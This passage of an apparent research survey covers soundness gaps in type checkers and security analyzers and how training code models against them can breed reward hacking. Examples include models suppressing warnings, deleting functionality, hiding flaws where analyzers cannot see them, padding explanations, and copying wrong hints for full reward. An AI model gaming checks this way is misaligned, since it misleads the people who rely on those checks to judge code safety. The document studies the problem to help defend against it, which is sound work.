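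Programmers don't seem to trigger the gap in Java's wildcard types by accident. Bierhoff (2022), in *Wildcards Need Witness Protection*, searched several hundred million lines of Java and found no case of the problem, with one false alarm. Bierhoff also proposed a fix and proved it sound for a core language that includes null, but the Java 17 compiler still accepted one of Amin and Tate's programs that exploit the gap. The programmers whose code Bierhoff searched had no reason to look for the gap, so the result is weak evidence about code from an optimization process that rewards whatever compiles.

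Scala's developers received a report of their version of the gap in 2008 but deferred it. According to a May 2023 comment on *soundness issue with path-dependent type on `null` path*, an entry in Scala's bug tracker, Scala 3 had not fixed it. Scala 3 has a feature that removes null from ordinary types, so programmers must write `String | Null` for a string variable that may be null. Scala's *Explicit Nulls* documentation describes it as off by default.

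Scala's explicit nulls feature is hard to turn on in existing code. Lau (2026), in *Transitioning to Explicit Nulls in Scala*, tried it on 1,928 projects, and 854 failed to compile. When Lau also turned on `unsafeNulls`, a setting that relaxes the new checks, only 16 failed. Lau concludes that the feature is mature enough to become the default in a future major version. `unsafeNulls` brings back some of the old unsoundness, but developers can find where it applies by searching the source and the compiler settings. Even without `unsafeNulls`, a field can hold null before the program initializes it, according to Scala's documentation, though another compiler option can catch this.

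### Rust

Programmers use Rust for software that needs direct control over memory, such as operating systems and browsers. Rust's type checker enforces a discipline called ownership. In its basic form, parts of a program that share a piece of data may not change it directly. This prevents a program from using memory it has already released, and it prevents data races, in which one thread changes data while another is using it.

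The ownership rules are too strict for some correct programs, including parts of Rust's own standard library. Rust therefore has `unsafe` blocks, in which a programmer can use raw pointers that the compiler does not track and call functions whose safety conditions it cannot check. The compiler still applies its other checks inside the block. A mistake with one of these extra operations can cause undefined behavior, which means the language places no limit on what the program does next.

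Library authors usually put unsafe code behind a safe interface, which must rule out undefined behavior for every possible caller that avoids `unsafe`. The compiler does not verify this. For example, a function might take a list and a position and read the item directly from memory. Unless the function first checks that the position lies within the list, a caller can make it read unrelated memory without writing `unsafe` anywhere.

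*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first machine-checked proof that this arrangement can be sound. The usual two-part proof of type soundness does not work because it assumes that all code follows the typing rules. *RustBelt* instead defines what each type guarantees about a program's behavior, regardless of how the code achieves it. For any library that contains unsafe code, this definition gives a condition to prove. If all the unsafe code in a program is in libraries that satisfy their conditions, and the rest passes the type checker, the program has no invalid memory accesses or data races.

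Jung and colleagues proved these conditions for versions of several important library components, including `Mutex`, a lock that lets only one thread at a time use the data it protects. Their proof concerns a model language, λRust, which omits some of Rust's features, including traits (Rust's shared interfaces) and the cleanup that runs when a program aborts an operation after an error. λRust also treats communication between threads more simply than Rust does. An unsafe library outside the proof may still be sound, but its users depend on its author's care.

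Rust has also had soundness bugs in its type system, so even a program without unsafe code might not have been safe. Jung and colleagues cite several, along with bugs in libraries, and their work on λRust uncovered one more. An earlier bug arose from combining libraries that each seemed safe on their own, a problem that checking libraries one by one could easily miss.

### Marked and unmarked gaps

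Some of these gaps leave a mark in the source, such as `any`, `unsafe` or an ignore comment. A team can find these marks with a text search, then count them, ask programmers to justify them, or ban them. Other gaps, such as the array rules and bugs in the checker, leave the code looking like any other code that passed.

| Language | Gap | Marked in the source? | Does a run-time check remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
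| TypeScript | `any`, type assertions, non-null assertions | Yes | Not of the type; some later operations fail |
| TypeScript | `any` returned by a library function | No | Not of the type; some later operations fail |
| TypeScript | Arrays and function parameters | No | Not of the type; some later operations fail |
| Python | Written `Any`, `cast`, ignore comments | Yes | Not of the declared type; the interpreter checks many operations |
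| Python | Implicit `Any`, incompatible subclasses | No | Not of the declared type; the interpreter checks many operations |
| Java | Array covariance | No | Yes, when the program stores an object |
| Java | Lists without a type parameter | No keyword, but the compiler can warn | Yes, at hidden casts |
| Java and Scala | The gap involving null | No | Amin and Tate's programs fail at hidden casts |
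| Rust | `unsafe` | Yes | None for raw pointers |
| Rust | Faulty unsafe code in a library | Only in the library | None in general |
| Rust | Bugs in the type system | No | None in general |

A mark shows only that a region is unchecked. Many casts are correct, and programmers often add them because they know something about a value that the checker cannot infer. Counting marks therefore overstates the number of real type errors in those regions and misses every error that involves an unmarked gap.

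Marked gaps are also much easier to use. Adding an ignore comment takes a few characters and works on almost any type error, whereas the gap involving null in Java went unnoticed for 12 years. A model under pressure to satisfy a type checker would probably find the marked gaps first, since they are common in published code. Some unmarked gaps also take no special knowledge to use, such as leaving out an annotation in Python or reading past the end of a list in TypeScript.

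Run-time checks can make it easier for tests to expose a wrong type. A Java test that reaches the faulty array assignment normally fails even if it never examines a result. A TypeScript test that runs only the first two lines of the `age` program passes unless it compares the output with 24.

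## How are static tools used to train and correct code models?

Developers can use a static tool to clean a code model's training data, help choose among several attempts, supply error messages for a revision, block certain code while the model is writing, or set the reward in reinforcement learning. The pressure on the model to satisfy the tool increases roughly in that order. A data filter acts once, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly changes the model toward whatever the tool accepts.

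### Filtering data and choosing among samples

Developers filter training data by running a tool over candidate examples and discarding or repairing the ones it flags. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that it ran all model-generated training code through a parser, which checks grammar, and a linter, which looks for likely mistakes and poor style. The model then revised the code that failed. According to *Infinite-Instruct* (2025), these checks caught problems including uninitialized variables, functions that the code never imported, and typing errors. Alibaba also used a parser for Qwen2.5-Coder, to remove code that could not be parsed.

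Defective programs that the tool misses stay in the data after filtering. In the earlier example of 100 programs, filtering with the unsound tool would reduce the share of defective programs from 40% to 15%.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer asks a model for several programs and keeps one that passes the tool. If the model's programs resemble those 100, the chosen one is good 85% of the time instead of 60%. Asking for more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it does not raise the 85%, because a yes-or-no result cannot distinguish good programs that pass from bad ones that pass.

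### Repair loops

In a repair loop, the model reads the tool's findings and tries again. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, built one for Python around GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and two tools. Bandit looks for security problems, and pylint mostly for errors and poor style. Each round has four steps:

1. Bandit and pylint examine the current program.
2. The loop picks a limited number of findings, favoring severe ones, and inserts each description into the code next to the line concerned.
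3. The model returns a complete new version.
4. The loop scores the new version and keeps it if the score is no worse than before.

A program loses 30 points for a severe security finding and 3 for a style problem, and it scores minus infinity if it fails its tests. Over ten rounds on 470 tasks, the share of programs with security findings fell from over 40% to 13%, and the share with readability problems fell from over 80% to 11%. These figures come from the same tools that guided the loop, so they do not include flaws that both tools miss.

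One of the paper's examples illustrates the risk. Bandit flagged a function that inserted a table name directly into a database query. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, the standard defense against tampering, and Blyth and colleagues count the finding as resolved. But the database, SQLite, accepts placeholders only for values, not table names, so the new function prints an error instead of counting rows. Tests should catch this, but if the old and new versions both fail their tests, the loop keeps the one with fewer or less severe findings.

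A repair loop does not alter the model itself, so nothing it learns in one task carries over to the next.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes code one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. Constrained decoding changes this choice with rules that exclude or disfavor tokens that would lead to forbidden code, or that steer the model toward required code, such as a safe version of a database call. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

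Someone must write the rules in advance. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, object that this requires knowing which vulnerability threatens each task. They tested one such method, CodeGuard+, on a model with 7 billion parameters. On a benchmark covering many kinds of flaws, the model produced working code with no detected flaw in 11% of tasks, with or without CodeGuard+. On database queries, it scored 56% with CodeGuard+ and 59% without. Yao and colleagues were comparing CodeGuard+ with their own method on benchmarks they had built or extended, so it may do better on other tasks.

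Static checks can also provide a reward during training, as in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023), where a compiler analyzed the unfinished program after each token.

### The reward and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring programs more likely. For secure code, the usual reward is

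r = (1 − λ)·(share of tests passed) + λ·(security score)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much security counts. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, set λ to 0.5, which weights the two parts equally.

Many recent projects train with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round works as follows:

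1. The model writes a group of programs for the same task.
2. The reward function scores each program.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. The result is the program's advantage.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in programs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. It limits the size of each change and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

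Suppose that a model writes four programs for one task, with λ = 0.5 and a security score of 1 for a clean scan and 0 otherwise:

| Program | Tests passed | Security score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and secure | 100% | 1 | 1.0 | +0.94 |
| B: has a flaw that the scanner reports | 100% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.41 |
| C: has a flaw that the scanner misses | 100% | 1 | 1.0 | +0.94 |
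| D: secure but unfinished | 40% | 1 | 0.7 | −0.47 |

The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so program A's advantage is (1.0 − 0.8) / 0.21, or about 0.94. Program C has the same advantage, so training reinforces it as strongly as A, while making the harmless program D less likely.

If all four programs earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as one reason developers sample many programs per task. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. With rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.98, the last program's advantage is −1.73, a larger penalty than program B received for a real vulnerability. A trivial scanner warning can therefore have a large effect on training when the programs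 are otherwise equal.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each reward with a prediction from a second model, which is typically about as large as the model being trained. GRPO doesn't need the second model because it compares each reward with the group's average instead.

### What the security score measures

Published systems differ most in the part of the reward that comes from static analysis. REAL, by Yao and colleagues, gives a yes-or-no score. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) lowers the reward for Bandit findings. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses pylint's overall grade, which reflects errors and style more than security.

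| System | Static tool | Score from the tool | Weight of the score | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Their own security detector, or mypy | 1 if it finds nothing, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | PPO |
| Sijwali and Saha | Bandit | Between 0 and 1 | 0.4 | PPO |
| Ouyang and colleagues | pylint | Grade out of 10, divided by 10 | The whole reward, or one of several equal parts | GRPO |

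### REAL

REAL's security detector traces whether user input can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database call, without passing through a safeguard. It covers 18 categories of weakness. Yao and colleagues say it puts soundness ahead of precision, compared with tools such as CodeQL and Bandit, although it relies on rules of thumb to recognize safeguards. For maintainability, they use the type checker mypy, set up to report missing annotations as defects. This stops a model from avoiding checks by leaving types out, though it could still satisfy the rule by writing `Any`. Code that does not run receives a reward of −1.

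The tests are an essential part of this reward. In early runs that rewarded only the absence of findings, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. Yao and colleagues later compared the parts of the reward systematically. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on 85 database tasks:

| Reward | Passed all tests | Passed the detector | Passed both |
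|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Detector only | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Tests and detector | 86% | 100% | 86% |

When the model was trained on tests alone, the detector flagged nearly all of its programs as vulnerable. The combined reward avoided this with almost no loss of working code. It also raised the share of tasks passing both checks from 11% to 62% on both the benchmark with many kinds of flaws and the one that used mypy. Training the same model to imitate good solutions reached 46% and 47%, respectively.

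The same detector set the reward and graded the results, so a 100% pass rate shows only that the detector found no problems; the programs could still be insecure. This makes it harder to interpret Yao and colleagues' finding that the detector is a better training signal than security tests, although models trained with it also passed more functional tests. Models trained on REAL's reward did worse on Le and colleagues' independent tests than the reward suggested.

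### SecureCodeRL and the flagging of `eval`

Sijwali and Saha designed their reward for models that fail almost every test, which would learn nothing if every failed program scored zero. Code gets a functional score of 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, 0.6 if it prints something, and up to 1.0 as it passes tests. The functional score makes up 60% of the reward, and the Bandit score makes up the other 40%.

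They tested the system on 20 programming-contest problems with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The best version produced valid syntax for 60% of them, up from 45%, and passed at least one test on only one problem. Bandit flagged no issues in any program, including those generated before reinforcement learning, so the pilot doesn't show whether the penalty works. Every version had an average reward of 0.40 or 0.41, almost exactly the reward for a clean Bandit report alone.

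Programs easily got clean reports because contest problems rarely require risky operations and broken code often contains nothing to flag. In Sijwali and Saha's comparison of existing models, StarCoder2-7B passed all tests on only 1.3% of problems, but 99.7% of its programs got clean reports.

The design narrows the soundness gap around `eval`, a function many analyses ignore. Bandit flags the call itself, so the program loses reward even though Bandit cannot determine what the text passed to `eval` will do. According to Blyth and colleagues, Bandit has lists covering 24 categories of risky functions and 15 of risky libraries. The design closes the gap only for the functions and libraries on these lists, and it also penalizes harmless uses of them.

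### Pylint as a reward

Ouyang and colleagues asked whether a static score could replace running tests. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard Python problems, using one reward at a time. Two models write code from left to right, as most language models do. The other two are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a separate benchmark graded by tests.

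| Model | Before training | Pylint reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| DiffuCoder (diffusion) | 65.2% | 67.7% | 59.1% |
| Dream-Coder (diffusion) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% |

The researchers conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to tests, and better for three of the four models. But the differences are small. Seed-Coder's gain amounts to one more solved problem out of HumanEval's 164, and each model had only one training run per reward. On some other benchmarks, the test reward did better for the same three models. The time savings are clearer, since running tests roughly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models. None of the benchmarks measured security.

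Rewarding DiffuCoder only for passing a very weak static check, whether its code parses, lowered its HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking but did not examine the programs to confirm it.

### Objections to scanners as rewards

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that security scanners are poorly suited to reinforcement learning. Scanners cover only a fixed set of flaws and languages. They are also slow, and each training step may need results for thousands of programs. Many require a complete program that compiles, but a typical training task asks for a single function.

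The evidence on CodeQL's reliability is mixed. Le and colleagues found that it missed 66% of the vulnerable cases in CWEval, a benchmark of security-critical tasks, and flagged 18% of the secure ones. But *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeQL agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs. That evaluation used 12 queries written for its scenarios along with 29 official ones, which may explain much of the difference. A developer who knows which flaws are likely in the training tasks can probably get a much better signal by writing custom queries than by relying on the standard ones.

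The objection about speed applies mainly to heavy tools such as CodeQL, since pylint added little to training time in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments. Bandit and pylint also do not require code that compiles into a complete program. But a tool that accepts an isolated function may still lack the context to judge it, as with `build_query` in the earlier toy program.

Wu and colleagues replaced the scanner with an 8-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on known vulnerabilities to judge whether code is secure. Their system, SecCoderX, specifies which type of weakness the model should look for in each task. On four benchmarks, the model found 81% of vulnerable samples on average, but only 59% of its alarms were correct.

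Writing tests for 24,000 training tasks would have cost too much, so SecCoderX instead rewards programs for resembling the original, the program the model wrote for the same task before training. A program earns 2 points if it is judged secure. It earns another point if its length is between 30% below and 50% above the original's, and loses 2 if it is less than half as long. The product of the security and length scores is then added to the total, and this product is multiplied by up to two if the program's structure is similar to the original's. Correct formatting earns one more point. A secure program with the original's length and structure therefore earns 8 points, an insecure one of normal length earns 2, and an empty one that the judge calls secure earns −3.

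Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder raised the share of secure programs on CWEval from 34% to 39%, but the average share of functional tests passed fell from 60% to 56%. A combined measure, which weights each secure program by the share of tests it passes, rose from 32.9% to 34.3%. The gain was larger on the other security benchmark, where a language model graded whether the code worked.

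A learned judge also has gaps, and they are harder to list than a scanner's. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* that tools give the same result every time, while learned judges' scores may drift as models change.

### What AI companies disclose

Public accounts of large-scale training give tests a much bigger role than static analysis. Masud and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers published through 2025 and recommend basing the main reward on the results of running the code whenever possible. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with reasoning rewards from fixed rules, such as matching known answers and executing code, and avoided learned judges at this stage to prevent reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that the success of this kind of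 training depends on reliable reward signals.

Meta and Alibaba have disclosed using parsers and linters to prepare training data, but their disclosures do not show that a clean scan or type check earned any reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published full descriptions of the rewards behind their current code models, so whether static tools contribute to them is not publicly known. It would not be surprising if they did, since the lighter tools take little compute to run. The published experiments with REAL, SecureCodeRL, SecCoderX and pylint all trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently to the same rewards.

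## Why would optimization lead a model into the gaps?

When a model is rewarded for clean reports, programs with hidden flaws become more common than safe ones only if they have some other advantage, such as a better score on another part of the reward.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes many programs for one task. In this example, with invented numbers, 60% are visibly unsafe (they have a flaw the analyzer reports), 30% are safe, and 10% are hidden-unsafe (they have a flaw the analyzer misses).

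A developer who discards the flagged programs keeps 40 out of every 100, of which 30 are safe and 10 are hidden-unsafe. The safe share rises to 75% and the hidden-unsafe share to 25%, but their ratio stays at 3 to 1.

With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, reinforcement learning ideally looks for the probabilities p′ that maximize

(average reward) − β · (average of log(p′(y)/p(y)))

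Here p(y) is the probability that the starting model writes program y, and p′(y) is the probability after training. The second average, taken over the trained model's programs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved. The number β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one program to another cannot improve the total, so r(y) − β·log(p′(y)/p(y)) must have the same value for every program, where r(y) is the program's reward. Solving for p′ gives

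p′(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Training multiplies each program's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If the reward depends only on the scan, safe and hidden-unsafe programs get the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1, as it did with filtering. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that for a yes-or-no reward, this solution approaches the filtered model as β shrinks toward zero.

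The reward can also include tests, using the formula from the previous section with λ = 0.5. If hidden-unsafe programs pass 90% of the tests and safe ones only 70%, perhaps because the safe version is harder to get right, their rewards are 0.95 and 0.85. With β = 0.05, the difference of 0.10 multiplies the odds in favor of the hidden-unsafe programs by exp(2), or about 7.4. For every 30 safe programs there are now about 74 hidden-unsafe ones, which make up 71% of the total. Visibly unsafe programs almost disappear, because even with 90% of the tests passed their reward is only 0.45.

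| Price of moving (β) | Visibly unsafe | Safe | Hidden-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 0.05 | Less than 0.1% | 29% | 71% |
| 0.02 | Less than 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

As β falls, the reward has more influence, and the share of programs with a clean report rises from 40% to almost 100%. The share of safe programs rises at first, then drops below its starting value. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A clean report is useful evidence of safety in the model's original output, but much weaker evidence after the model has been heavily optimized to produce clean reports.

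The model drifts toward hidden-unsafe programs because they score higher on the tests and the soundness gap lets them pass the analyzer. If instead the safe programs passed 90% of the tests and the hidden-unsafe ones 70%, the hidden-unsafe share at β = 0.05 would be about 4%. The exact percentages are not a forecast, since GRPO rescales rewards within each group and some developers drop the penalty.

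### Four ways to get a clean report

Suppose that an analyzer flags a function because it inserts a customer's text directly into a database query. A model can get rid of the warning in four ways:

| Change | Does the feature still work? | Does the flaw remain? | What could expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix: send the text separately, so that it cannot alter the query | Yes | No | Nothing to expose |
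| Deleting functionality: remove the query | No | No | Tests of the feature |
| Suppressing the warning: tell the analyzer to ignore the line | Yes | Yes | A search for suppressions |
| Moving the behavior: reach the same query through code the analyzer cannot follow | Yes | Yes | Security tests or a careful review |

The scan gives all four the same score, though a real fix often takes the most work. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) presents a system that uses a language model to sort warnings from the analyzer SonarQube, fixing those it judges correct and suppressing those it judges to be false alarms. Some fixes need coordinated changes in several files, whereas a single comment silences every warning on a line. The suppressions in this system are legitimate because its designers asked for them, but the same comment would also silence a warning about a real flaw.

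Code can lose functionality and still pass its tests. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) mentions a server bound to a loopback address, which only programs on the same computer can reach, so the mistake shows up only when someone deploys the server. False alarms make such losses more likely because they penalize correct code. Le and colleagues designed their security reward to penalize a program only for a violation observed while it runs. They argue that repeated false alarms would push a model toward over-defensive programs that do less.

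A model can move the behavior without intending to deceive. It might reorganize its code for an unrelated reason and happen to break the path the analyzer was following. If the warning disappears and the reward rises, training still reinforces the change.

### What favors or blocks the drift

How far a model drifts depends first on how often it already writes such code. The formula multiplies starting probabilities, so a program with a probability of zero stays at zero. If hidden-unsafe programs made up 0.1% of the original output instead of 10%, the same training would raise them to only about 2%. The training algorithm also gets few examples of rare programs to learn from. In groups of 64 samples, a pattern that occurs once in 1,000 programs appears in about 6% of groups.

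The KL penalty does little to prevent shortcuts that the starting model already used. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages a model from producing outputs that the starting model would rarely write, but not from abandoning outputs that it used to write. A model can therefore collapse onto a few of these shortcuts with little penalty. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise reports that the gains from reinforcement learning can come more from selecting among strategies in the original training data than from improving a strategy. For a code model, suppressions and type casts are likely shortcuts of this kind.

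The second condition is that the unsafe version is easier to write. A safe program may need an extra check, a different library or changes in several places, and each addition could cause a test to fail. The unsafe version has no such advantage where the safe one is just as easy to write, as with many standard database calls.

Tests can remove the advantage by catching the flaw. If security tests reduced the pass rate of hidden-unsafe programs from 90% to 60%, those programs' share at β = 0.05 would be about 11% instead of 71%. Ordinary tests rarely catch it, because a query that an outsider can tamper with still returns the right answer for honest customers.

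Finally, the analyzer may flag the construct that hides the flaw, as Bandit does with `eval`. In the worked example, the hidden-unsafe programs would then lose the security half of their reward and almost disappear. But if the model already uses another construct that the analyzer neither understands nor flags, it might shift to that one.

### Training against a lenient checker

Researchers can rarely observe when a proxy diverges from the real goal, because they have no exact score for the real goal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with such a score, in which models explain authorization decisions rather than write code. Each policy is an ordered list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's request to use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role and whether a message contains personal data. The model reads the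 policy, the request and the decision, then writes two to four sentences explaining it.

Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can check them all and determine which features mattered. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the decision, whatever the others are. It is minimal if dropping any feature would remove that guarantee. The exact reward is high when an explanation covers a minimal sufficient set and cites few features that belong to no such set.

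A model with 4 billion parameters initially scored 0.731 on policies it had not seen in training. After 150 steps of training on the exact reward, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871.

They then trained the same starting model with a checker that tests only whether the cited features are sufficient. It doesn't penalize irrelevant features, so an explanation that cites nearly everything gets nearly full marks. The proxy reward ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the true reward ended at 0.639. The models had learned to pad their explanations with extra features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second, although the explanations got shorter. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The checker scored it 1.00, but its true reward was 0.55.

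Padding has the same kind of advantage as the hidden-unsafe programs in the worked example. A concise explanation loses marks if it omits one necessary feature, and padding makes such omissions rare.

Arunkumar and colleagues tried seven types of faulty checker and found four types of outcome. For comparison, the starting score was 0.731, and the exact reward raised it to 0.871.

| Outcome | Fault in the checker | True reward after training |
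|---|---|---|
| Hacked | Ignores irrelevant features (two checkers) | 0.639 to 0.692 |
| Starved | Looks only for the right decision, "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Diluted | Misreads each feature at random, 5% to 30% of the time | 0.641 to 0.821 |
| Harmless | Lacks one of the policy's rules, lumps similar features together, or relies on a language model to read the explanation | 0.806 to 0.875 |

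The starved model learned almost nothing because nearly every explanation contained the right decision and received the full reward. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the explanations in the group received the same reward.

The harmless checkers often gave the wrong score but usually put explanations in the right order. The checker with a missing rule scored explanations far too low, yet models trained with it ended up about as good as those trained on the exact reward, as expected, since subtracting the group's average cancels a uniform error. Before training, the researchers measured how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The rate was 21% for the checker that tested only sufficiency and 3% for one that lumped features together. For the same amount of misranking, overly generous checkers did about 2.3 times as much damage as overly harsh ones. A soundness gap makes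 an analyzer too generous, while a false alarm makes it too harsh.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, they found a smaller effect in the same direction. The sufficiency checker lowered the true reward in all ten repeat runs compared with training on the exact reward, and in seven the loss exceeded two standard errors. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested three technical explanations for the difference and ruled them all out. The ratio of 2.3 is also uncertain, since the repeat runs gave 3.2 with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

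A model's skill also seems to matter. The second model lost only 0.017 at first, but it lost 0.087 after longer preparatory training made it better at the task. A weak model may be unable to exploit a gap that a more skilled one can. When the researchers trained on real public policies, the task was so easy that the model learned nothing from most steps, and they could not detect any damage. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, so the experiment gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a frontier code model.

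### Drift without a difference in reward

According to the formula, programs with equal rewards keep their relative odds. Real training can depart from this, since a model cannot represent every set of probabilities and its training steps may never reach the ideal solution.

Dymetman demonstrates the first problem with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepts a sequence if its first and last digits match. The toy model chooses the last digit by looking only at the middle one, so it cannot in general match the last digit to the first, but it can repeat one digit throughout. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. All nine acceptable sequences earned the same reward, but the repetitive ones were easier for this model to produce reliably. If a hidden-unsafe pattern is the simplest way to get a clean report,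 a code model could settle on it for the same reason.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the training steps themselves. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check sets the reward. Their theory assumes that the check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, that training has no KL penalty, and that it proceeds in exact, infinitely small steps. The share of errors among accepted answers then grows exactly when

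(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

G stands for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers. Each s is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises that group's probability fastest, and q is the current share of errors among accepted answers. The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. For a code model, learning to finish every function might have this effect if it helps simple, flawed versions more than careful ones. The second term is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so an increase in these errors can lead to further increases.

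In the simplest case, there is one possible answer of each kind, and the model can adjust each one's score separately. The condition is then that the accepted error is more likely than the correct answer. If the model writes the safe program 30% of the time and the one with a hidden flaw 10% of the time, training would favor the safe program. But if the 30% is split among 30 different safe programs with a probability of 1% each, and the hidden flaw is in a single program with a probability of 10%, training would favor the flawed program, because the model writes it more often than any one safe program.

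In simulations with simple models, the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the beginning.

Moya and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a half-billion-parameter language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules, giving a 12-digit answer. The checker read only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other ten contained at least one error, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs.

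Correct answers and copied hints earned equal rewards, so drift can occur without a second reward term. However, the researchers had taught the model to copy hints before reinforcement learning began, and accepted errors already outnumbered correct answers, 39% to 31%. The result fits the theory's prediction for a habit that is already common, but it does not show that a model would discover such a shortcut on its own.

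The same paper proves that the training record alone cannot reveal the problem. Two training runs can receive the same verdicts from the same checker even though every accepted answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The model then receives the same updates in both runs, and the logs are identical. An alarm that relies only on those logs must go off in both runs or in neither. Collecting more verdicts from the same checker does not help, but outside knowledge can. For example, a developer may know that a certain construct often hides flaws.

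Moya and colleagues supplied that knowledge by checking a random sample of accepted answers and adjusting the training to make the errors they found less likely. When they checked about a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the model's final answers were correct. A program could check answers exactly in their task, but checking whether code is secure usually takes further tests or a human reviewer, and both can also miss flaws.

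## What happened when models were optimized against security analyzers?

When researchers use security analyzers to guide code models, the analyzers' verdicts often improve much more than independent measures of security do. Part of the difference arises because models delete risky code, break programs or act on false alarms. There is far less evidence on whether models also learn to put flaws where an analyzer cannot find them.

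### FALCON

Le and colleagues ran the most direct test. They built an alternative to static analysis, called FALCON, and compared it with CodeQL and other sources of feedback. FALCON runs the code instead of reading it:

1. A language model, called the attacker, writes short scripts that call the code under test with hostile inputs. The scripts contain no expected results.
2. A filter discards scripts that would give misleading evidence, for example because they replace the function they are supposed to test.
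3. A verifier examines the record of each run for a security violation. It looks for crashes, then applies 21 fixed rules, and passes any unclear cases to a language model.

If the verifier finds a violation, the coding model receives the input and the record of the run as a counterexample. If no script exposes a violation, the program passes, so FALCON has its own false negatives, the flaws that its scripts do not trigger. The best attacker that Le and colleagues tried exposed a violation in 20% of tasks with one script per task and in 40% with 10 to 20 scripts.

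### Five rounds of repair

The researchers first compared FALCON with three other sources of feedback in a repair loop. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote programs for the 119 tasks in CWEval and revised them over five rounds. The tasks cover five programming languages and include tests of functionality and security. The researchers hid these tests from the model and all four feedback sources. The held-out score is the share of programs that pass both kinds of test.

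| Source of feedback | Rise in the share of programs that the source accepted | Change in the held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | +6.7 points |
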